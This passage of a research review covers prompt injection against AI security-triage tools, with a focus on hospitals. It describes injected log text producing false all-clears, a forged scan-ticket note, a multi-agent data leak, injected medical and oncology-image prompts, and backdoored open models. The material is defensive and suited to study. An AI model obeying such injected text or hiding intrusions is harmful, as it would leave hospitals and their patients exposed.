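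Some designs prevent the model from writing commands. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model can only choose from a closed list of actions. A separate manager program turns the choice into a prepared command and checks every value in it. Injected text therefore can't add a new command, but it may still make the model choose the wrong machine or no action.

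*SOCpilot* (2026) checks a model's whole response plan for steps that break policy before anyone carries it out. One such step is restoring a machine before investigators have examined it, which can destroy evidence. A plan to do nothing might pass such a check because it contains no forbidden step.

The check should follow fixed rules where possible, because a model that judges actions can make mistakes. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which a classifier allowed a coding agent to start a malicious process. When the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the process, the classifier blocked the attempt. The agent never followed instructions from the attacker's website, so this was not a typical injection. Willison agrees with the researcher who found the problem that unattended agents need a sandbox, limited network access and no access to stored credentials.

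### Letting one model read and another act

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. This limit applies until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

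An agent that triages security logs already reads untrusted text and sees sensitive data, so under this rule it should not change anything without supervision. Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration depended on an agent that read hostile log entries and could change DNS records. But Meta states that its rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's response, which would include a false all-clear.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow the principle to different degrees, each at some cost in flexibility:

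- **Action selector.** The model turns a request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the results. It could start a standard search for an analyst but could not read the logs that the search returns.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data. Injected text can't add a call but can change what goes into one. This suits a routine report better than an investigation, where each finding determines what to look up next.
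- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each record and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers.
- **Two models.** A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.
- **Code, then execute.** The privileged model writes the whole task as a program, which can call the quarantined model.
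- **Context minimisation.** The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply. This protects against a malicious user rather than a malicious log.

Map-reduce, in which the model reads each record separately, suits triage quite well. An injected record can corrupt only the model's answer about that record, so a forged ending can't make the model disregard the records that follow. The model would also never see together instructions split across several entries, as in Karanjai and colleagues' attack. But an attacker mostly wants to hide his own record, and he can still do that. The model also can't notice that fifty failed logins came before a successful one.

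The best-known version of the code design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose an analyst asks a CaMeL agent to handle an alert. The privileged model receives only her request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the log lines and uses the quarantined model to classify whether they show an attack. If the quarantined model's answer is yes, the program opens an incident; otherwise it closes the alert.

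Ordinary software runs this program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and can check these labels against the organisation's policies before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable and can't send instructions back to the privileged model.

In this program, however, what happens to the alert depends on one such value. If the attacker's text gets the quarantined model to answer no, the program closes the alert. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because the plan already contained both outcomes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise finds that separating the models stops injected tool calls but does not keep injected content out of the values the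 plan uses.

A policy could forbid the software from closing an alert when its verdict is based on attacker-controlled fields. But most verdicts about web requests or logins depend partly on such fields, so a person would have to review most of those alerts.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a database agent, a coordinating agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The first two handled an instruction hidden in the database as data, but the coordinating agent then included it in a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

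### How much security these designs buy, and at what cost

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested two defences on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Splitting the work between agents with different tool rights cut the success rate to 0.31%, or two attacks. Restricting the agents' messages to JSON without splitting the rights was much less effective, cutting the rate to 14.18%. With both measures, no attack succeeded.

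In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on five models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Their separate channels reduced it to zero. The average depends heavily on older models such as GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% with CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test could not show any benefit for that model. The researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

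CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't adjust to what a tool returns.

Other tests found even larger losses:

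- In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may explain part of the gap.
- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its data policies switched on. The paper's own system lets programmers approve specific exceptions, which recovers some tasks at a measured cost in security.
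- In *The Same Zero* (2026), a defence that fixed the agent's tools in advance stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded without a defence, so the agent lost most of its usefulness to remove a small risk.

Separation also uses more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for Fides, a comparable design that calls the planning model again with the full history at every step. The difference would be noticeable in a SOC that processes thousands of alerts a day.

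Most of these figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so they are only a rough guide to security work. The loss might be small for triage that always follows the same steps. It would probably be larger for an open-ended investigation, where an analyst can't list the necessary queries in advance.

In the latest available account, a version of his article published by SC Media in 2026, McKerchar writes that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL exists. He also writes that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design, and names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. Sandboxes are much more common, though users often have to switch them on. Cloudflare's managed security service keeps evidence collection separate from the model's reasoning, so a company can use part of the idea without building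 all of CaMeL.

### Detection that the model cannot silence

Other parts of the SOC have to catch the false verdicts that get past these designs. A conventional detection rule processes the same hostile text as the model but only compares it with a pattern, so instructions in the text can't make it ignore a match. An attacker can still reword his request to avoid matching the pattern. This protection is lost if the model can close the rule's alert.

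Pandey and Bhujang therefore want the model's output to be only advisory for high-severity detections. A team could let the model raise the priority of these alerts but never lower it or close them. Analysts would then have to clear more false alarms by hand. Canale's models correctly closed most false alarms, so restricting the model on every alert would lose most of its benefit. It makes more sense to restrict it only on alerts from the most serious rules, and to include among them some rules that use measurements the attacker can't fill with text, such as how much data a database sends out.

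For other alerts, Pandey and Bhujang want benign verdicts to cite the fields that support them. This is a start, but a cited field may contain false information, so the software has to compare the claim with a record that the attacker can't edit. Pandey and Bhujang would also allow the tool to recommend no action only if the evidence is explicit and software can check it, though they did not test this.

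They also recommend tracking where each field came from throughout the interface. An analyst's screen could show the raw record beside the summary and mark any text an outsider wrote, which would make altered details like Neaves's false addresses easier to spot.

Teams also need to check alerts that the model has closed, as Wilson advises, because otherwise nobody looks at them again. If analysts reread a random 10% of closed alerts, and the model has wrongly closed five from one intrusion, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). If it has wrongly closed only one, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore useful for estimating how often the model wrongly closes alerts, but unreliable for catching a particular intruder.

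### What human reviewers catch

Many of these controls end with a person who approves an action or checks a verdict. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners, most participants insisted on keeping a human in the loop, and they were more concerned about over-reliance on the model than about invented facts. Many were still willing to adopt the tools, citing competitive pressure.

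However, tired reviewers are unreliable. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, reports that analysts facing a constant stream of unimportant alerts write rules that suppress whole groups of them, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign. An analyst who already trusts a severity score will probably trust a fluent summary too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the same problem with approvals, where an overloaded person may confirm an unsafe action.

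Over-trust in automation also occurs outside security. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. A false all-clear can cause both, because an analyst may read it and close the alert, or may never see the alert and so miss the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this over-trust with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

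An AI assistant's good performance can make the problem worse. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a team that at first checked everything its assistant suggested, but began to step in only when necessary as the assistant proved accurate. The paper presents this as a sensible adjustment, which it probably was for ordinary alerts. But accuracy on ordinary alerts is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle alerts containing text meant to deceive it, and an attacker benefits from the analysts' trust.

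According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less blindly on a recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. This suggests showing SOC analysts the raw fields before the model's verdict, and linking each of the model's claims directly to its evidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how such displays change analysts' decisions to escalate, so the benefit in a SOC is uncertain.

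Nakajima suggests that reviewers ask whether the agent's response follows the required format, contains suspicious commands or goes beyond the expected scope. These questions would help against a hijacked agent, but a false report that no threat exists could pass all three checks, so reviewers also need to ask what evidence supports the conclusion.

Reviewing everything would remove much of the reason to use a model. Canale's simulated company has 85 alerts a day, which would take one person just over four hours to review at three minutes each. A company with 200 staff might manage this, but a large hospital group probably could not, and would have to save careful review for high-severity alerts and consequential actions.

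### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance on AI agents written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The 30-page guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The agencies want organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and treat human oversight as a prerequisite.

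According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies also advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. An agent that investigates intrusions and isolates machines is hard to reconcile with this advice, because its work involves sensitive data and is not low-risk. An agent that only collects evidence for an analyst is closer to what the agencies recommend.

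*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called in August for sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls to deal with misbehaving AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that CISA, the NSA and the US standards institute NIST listed in October for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting.

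David C advises organisations to consider logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, so that investigators have the records they need. He also suggests watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Logging also needs testing, because Jing's log silently lost 9.66% of the records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did.

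The advice to keep people involved conflicts with the need to respond quickly. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports on new CISA guidance from December. If an attacker's agent can move through a network in minutes, waiting for an analyst to wake up and approve each step may be too slow.

An organisation can resolve part of this conflict by approving some responses in advance. Software might automatically isolate an ordinary office laptop for an hour when a conventional rule matches, since a person can easily reverse that. The model's output alone should not trigger isolation, because an attacker could then use false evidence to disconnect healthy machines. Clinical systems need separate rules because isolating one can endanger patients.

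### One alert with a false all-clear

Suppose the attacker at the hospital's appointment website adds a note to his user agent saying that his request is part of an approved security scan, with a ticket number. His SQL injection works, and the database returns thousands of patients' appointments. The SIEM's rule matches the database code in the username field and raises an alert. The triage model treats the note as true, labels the event harmless and summarises it as a scheduled scan.

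The table considers each control separately and assumes that the model has already made this mistake.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only permissions | Any attempt to run commands or change settings | The false label and summary |
| Policy check on tool calls | The closure, if the team treats closing an alert as a change that needs approval | The closure, if the team allows it as routine |
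| Separate reading and acting models | Any extra tool call that the note requests | The answer "harmless", which makes the plan close the alert |
| Alert that the model can't close | The closure, so the alert stays in the queue | The delay, if an analyst reads the summary and leaves the alert for later |
| Software check of the ticket | An invented ticket, or a real one for another time or machine | A scan that really is taking place from the same address |
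| Raw record beside the summary | The note itself, if the analyst reads it | An analyst who reads only the summary |
| Separate rule on database traffic | The unusually large reply | A theft small enough to look normal |
| Random check of closed alerts | The mistake, if the alert is in the sample | The mistake in every other case |

The software check probably gives the most protection for the effort. It looks up the ticket in the hospital's records and compares the approved time and source address with those of the request. An outsider can easily invent a ticket number, but he can't easily add a ticket to the hospital's system or receive the database's reply at the approved scanner's address. If he gives no ticket number, or the ticket system is unavailable, the software can't confirm his story and should keep the alert open.

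An intruder who already controls the scanner could pass this check by attacking during a real scan. The rule on database traffic might still catch him, because an approved scan is no reason for thousands of appointment records to leave the database. The hospital would need to send that alert directly to a person, so that the triage model could not merge it with the scan alert and close both.

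## What is different in hospitals

No published test or reported incident appears to involve prompt injection against a hospital's security tools. The nearest experiment, by Pandey and Bhujang, used logs modelled on general network traffic. The risk to hospitals is therefore an inference from how hospitals run their computers and from tests on clinical models, which answer medical questions or describe scans.

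### Small teams, shared providers and old devices

Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before counting holidays and sick leave. A hospital with two or three security staff has to either leave its alerts unwatched at night or pay an outside provider to watch them.

A provider spreads the cost over many customers by using the same software, and possibly the same model and prompt, for all of them. An attacker who finds wording that fools the model at one hospital could then reuse it at the others, but the provider can also fix the weakness for every customer at once. The provider's analysts rarely know the wards, so they may see a server sending unusual traffic without knowing that it holds the drug charts for intensive care. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, a single hidden instruction worked best when the model had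 only a handful of records to summarise, as it might at a small hospital on a quiet night.

Many medical devices can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. A scanner or infusion pump may depend on an operating system that no longer gets updates, and the hospital often can't install software on it without the manufacturer's approval. Simonds (2026), writing for the security company Darktrace in *Healthcare’s OT Cybersecurity Gap*, says hospitals rely on connected medical devices more than ever. In its *Midyear global health care outlook*, Deloitte lists outdated equipment among the risks hospitals should map and warns about flat networks, in which few internal barriers stop an intruder from moving between machines.

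Without EDR, the security team sees such a device only through network records. These consist mostly of addresses, times and data volumes, which give an attacker little room to write instructions. But network records produce fewer alerts than EDR would. If a model dismisses the one alert about an infected scanner, there may not be another until the intruder reaches a machine that runs EDR.

### How patients' and clinics' text could reach a security tool

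Hospitals take in a great deal of text from outsiders. *AI Enables Both Efficiency and a New Attack Surface in US Healthcare* (Cheek, 2026) lists referral letters, patient portal messages, intake forms and imaging studies among the inputs that hospital models now process. Other text arrives in formats that people seldom look at directly. HL7 messages carry admissions, orders and test results between computer systems. Medical image files have a header with fields such as the patient's name and a description of the scan, and an outside imaging centre may have filled in those fields.

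Most of this text stays in clinical software, but some could reach a SOC indirectly. A mail filter may flag a referral letter and pass it to a triage tool. Software that routes HL7 messages may copy the faulty line of a malformed message into an error log that the SIEM collects. An analyst may also ask a model to examine a suspicious image file.

A hospital can close part of this route by logging only the message's identifier and an error code, which also keeps patients' details out of the SIEM. An analyst who needs the original message can still look it up.

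Text from inside the hospital can also be unsafe. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that ordinary database attacks, such as SQL injection, can lead to prompt injection if a model later reads the altered data. The attacker at the appointment website could use his database access to change an appointment note. A model that retrieved the note weeks later would receive it from the hospital's own database, with no sign that an outsider wrote it.

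### Keeping patient data in the building

Security logs can contain patient data too, for example in file names, web addresses and usernames. Goh, Liu and colleagues argue in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) that privacy rules in health care often make it necessary to run a non-proprietary model locally. This may overstate the legal position in the United States, where a hospital can share patient data with an outside firm that signs a contract to protect it. Still, a hospital that runs a model locally doesn't have to negotiate such a contract or rely on the firm to honour it.

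Some of the models that a hospital could run itself did badly in the experiments described earlier, including Qwen3-235B in Nakajima's and Llama 3.3 in Shah's. But open models are not always the weaker choice. In Shah's test, Kimi K2.5, which is also open, was much less likely to run an injected command than Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The hospital's hardware may matter more than the licence. Kimi K2.5 needs far more computing power than a small hospital is likely to buy. A machine the hospital could afford would run something closer to the small models that the Emerging Evaluations Project tested, some of which were very easy to mislead. A hospital that chooses a local model for privacy may therefore get one that is easier to fool. An attacker can also download the same model and practise attacks on it without an account that anyone could suspend.

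Goh and colleagues also warn of tampering. Someone can alter an open model's parameters and republish it, and the altered copy may score as well as the original on standard tests. They cite research by Anthropic in which hidden behaviours survived the usual methods of safety training. A triage model with such a behaviour might label any alert containing a particular word as harmless, so the attacker would not need to write persuasive text.

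Hospitals can easily check that a downloaded model matches the developer's published fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since its release, but not that the developer's version was clean. Goh and colleagues also want independent tests for hidden behaviours, which a small hospital would have to get from its supplier.

### What tests on clinical models found

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes staged conversations in which a patient asked a model about treatment. The 12 scenarios included a person with diabetes and a pregnant woman with nausea. The injected text steered the model towards an unsuitable remedy, which was red ginseng in the milder cases and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in one of the worst. For the most dangerous recommendations, the text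 cited invented studies or guidelines.

The researchers ran each scenario three times on three small models, with and without the injected text. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%) with the injected text and in 4 of 108 without it. With the injected text, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

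A refined version of the thalidomide attack succeeded against larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in four of five. This follow-up covered only one scenario, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of advice.

These rates do not apply to instructions hidden in a referral letter or a log. The researchers altered the patient's own message, as malicious code in a web browser might, and a model is supposed to follow what its user writes. The rate also depends heavily on the task, even for the same model. GPT-4o mini gave the unsafe medical advice every time, but when it labelled security events in Pandey and Bhujang's study, some kinds of injected text never worked.

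The conversations also suggest that questioning a false answer may not correct it. After the patient asked about safety, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 conversations. Part of this was ordinary error, since the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that stage in 10 of 36 conversations without injected text. An analyst who doubts a summary should probably open the raw record instead of asking the same model whether it is sure.

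*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that are more like hidden text in logs, because many of them put the instruction in the data itself. The researchers used 18 medical images of confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides. The injected text told the model to report that the organ looked healthy. It appeared in the written request, in the image itself or in an image shown before it, and some of it was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. The table gives the share of cancers that each model missed.

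| Model | Without injected text | With injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All four models date from 2024 and missed many cancers even without an attack, but the injected text made every one of them much worse. Clusmann and colleagues note that an attacker might not have to break into the hospital, because outside radiologists routinely send in images on discs or through a server.

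The study also tested two defences. One was a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content and could replace the first copy's answer. The other was an instruction to behave ethically. Neither defence helped three of the models, alone or in combination. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. A SOC that uses a second model to check the first is likely to have a similar problem if both read the same hostile text.

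The same mechanism applies to security tools. A model that falsely reports a healthy liver and one that falsely clears an alert have both accepted a claim from the data they were supposed to judge. The consequences depend on the people and systems around the model. A radiologist normally looks at the scan herself, whereas an analyst may never see an alert that the model has closed. However, a SOC can compare the model's verdict with detection rules and network measurements that the injected text doesn't influence.

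### The harm from a laboratory that stops working

The best-documented case of a cyberattack harming patients is the attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, a criminal gang called Qilin infected its computers with ransomware, which encrypted files and made its systems unusable. The attack shows how an undetected intrusion can harm patients, although it did not involve prompt injection.

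After a cyberattack, family doctors in six boroughs could not order blood tests. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reports that the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. In the sixteenth week after the attack, the trusts were still postponing a few of each.

Counts of the injuries differ. Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (January 2025) gives two cases of major harm, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of minor harm. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* gives a later count of 170 cases, of which one was severe, 14 moderate and 155 low. Staff may have reclassified some cases between the two counts.

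King's College Hospital's trust investigated one patient's death and found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the cyberattack, had contributed to it, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). This was the first time health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the delay was one of several factors.

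Hospitals much further away also lost data through the same supplier. Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* reports that, about two years after the attack, a trust in Bedfordshire disclosed the theft of data on just under 30,000 patients. A shared security provider would create a similar dependence, with the added problem that it might control its customers' machines.

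Patients were harmed because the laboratory's computers stopped working, which delayed blood tests. A defender who disconnects a laboratory server because of a false alarm can harm patients in the same way. This should do less harm overall, because staff can reconnect a healthy server as soon as they recognise the mistake, while Synnovis needed months to recover. But a few hours without test results, or a few minutes without a device that is supporting a patient, can be dangerous.

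One rule for isolation does not suit every machine, because disconnecting some machines does more harm than disconnecting others. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *M* the harm from leaving a real intrusion alone, and *D* the harm from disconnecting the machine. If isolation would stop the intrusion completely, it is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than *D*, so the threshold for *p* is *D*/*M*. If a missed intrusion would do a thousand times as much harm as disconnecting an office laptop, the hospital should isolate the laptop when the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.1%. If disconnecting a records server would do a quarter as much harm as the intrusion, the threshold is 25%.

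Injected text can raise or lower the model's estimate of *p*. A false all-clear lowers it, so the intrusion continues. False evidence of an infection raises it, and an agent with permission to isolate machines may then disconnect a healthy server. An attacker could use this to disrupt a hospital, or demand money to stop, without any ransomware.

The value of *D* also changes from hour to hour. Disconnecting a scanner may be harmless at midnight but harmful during an emergency examination. Security logs seldom show whether a device is attached to a patient, so neither the model nor a remote analyst can work out the harm without calling the ward.

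When a device has no EDR, the security team has to disconnect it through the network. If the network has few internal divisions, the team may have to cut off a whole group of devices to isolate one. With better divisions, the team could block an infusion pump's access to the internet while keeping its connection to the nurses' station. The narrower block lowers *D*, so the hospital can act on weaker evidence.

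### The duties that apply now

The HIPAA Security Rule sets US standards for protecting electronic patient data. It applies to hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle such data for them. The rule requires them to assess the risks to the data but does not mention prompt injection.

HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, describes an AI assistant that documented visits for more than two million patients a week. The assistant's vendor listed compliance with HIPAA, the security standard ISO 27001 and several other schemes, but HiddenLayer says none of them requires protection against prompt injection. The general duty to assess risks could still cover prompt injection, so a hospital whose security tool reads text from outsiders should include it in its written risk assessment. The hospital should not take a vendor's certificate as evidence that anyone has tested for prompt injection.

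A stricter rule has been pending since January 2025. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) is the US health department's proposal to revise the current one. Among other things, hospitals would have to:

- use multi-factor authentication and encryption, with limited exceptions
- divide their networks into separate parts
- commission a penetration test at least once a year
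- have written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours

Suppliers would have to tell a hospital within 24 hours if they activated their emergency plans. None of these measures is specific to AI, but a divided network and a tested recovery plan would limit the damage from a manipulated AI agent as well as from ransomware.

Hospitals have objected to the cost. Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027* gives the department's estimate of about $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that more than 100 hospital systems and other health organisations asked the department in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal. In March 2026, the responsible official said her office had not decided which parts to adopt, if any.

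Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* reports that the government now classes the Security Rule revision as a long-term action. When HHS finished a separate revision of the privacy rules in November, new security rules were still expected in 2027, according to National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026). Until then, the existing Security Rule applies.

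In the European Union, the NIS2 directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large hospitals through each country's law. These hospitals must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and plan how to keep working during an attack. When a hospital becomes aware of a significant incident, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A false all-clear from an AI security tool could delay both reports, because the hospital would not yet know about the incident.

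Guidance for the health sector is more specific about AI, but it is voluntary. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes AI Cyber Third Party Guide* (April 2026) announced advice on managing outside suppliers of AI tools. Black Book Research's *Black Book Report Warns Hospital AI Adoption Is Outpacing Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) recommends that no agent have broader privileges than the human role it supports. It also warns hospitals that a product using AI to speed up security work doesn't necessarily protect the hospital's AI systems. Deloitte advises against putting AI at the centre of security operations but encourages hospitals to use current models to look for weaknesses.

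### What a small hospital can afford

Some of the most useful protections are settings and contract terms, which require staff time but little equipment. A hospital can give its security tool read-only access and list the machines that no software may isolate automatically, with the telephone number of a person on each ward who knows whether a device is in use. The list has to include shared systems such as the laboratory server, whose loss would affect many wards.

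If an outside provider does the monitoring, the hospital can't change most of the settings itself, so it has to ask about them before signing:

- Does a language model read the hospital's logs, and can it close an alert?
- Do analysts see the original record beside the model's summary?
- Does the provider keep each customer's data separate?
- Whom will the provider call before it disconnects a clinical machine?
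- How long will it keep a record of what the model read?

How long a provider keeps the model's inputs matters because investigations can take a long time. According to Computer Weekly, Synnovis took nearly 18 months to complete its forensic investigation. If a provider deletes the inputs after 90 days, investigators may be unable to tell whether injected text hid an intrusion.

The hospital can also insist that alerts from a few detection rules for serious threats go directly to a person. These rules could cover signs of ransomware, new administrator accounts and unusually large transfers from the records database. The provider may charge for the extra work, so the hospital should choose rules that seldom cause false alarms.

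A hospital that already pays for a penetration test can have the testers put harmless instructions in a few fields that attackers can write to and see whether the alerts still reach an analyst. This would test the provider's whole system, including its parser and its staff. A few attempts can reveal a serious weakness, but they are too few to establish that the tool is safe.

Staff may also connect AI tools that the security team has never checked. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) identifies unauthorised AI agents as a new danger for hospitals, so an inventory of AI tools and their permissions is another inexpensive measure. It should include the AI features that suppliers add to existing products through updates.

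A small hospital probably lacks the means to build a system like CaMeL, train a guardrail classifier on hospital logs or run a large local model. If it can afford only a weak local model, it would do better to use the model for summaries and searches, and rely on conventional rules and the provider's analysts to determine which alerts to close.

A hospital needs a way to treat patients while its computers are unavailable, whatever security tools it buys. Paper forms, printed medication lists and an agreement with another laboratory for urgent tests help whether ransomware has encrypted a server or a misled agent has disconnected it. Hospitals also need backups to recover from ransomware, and the security agent should not have permission to change or delete them.
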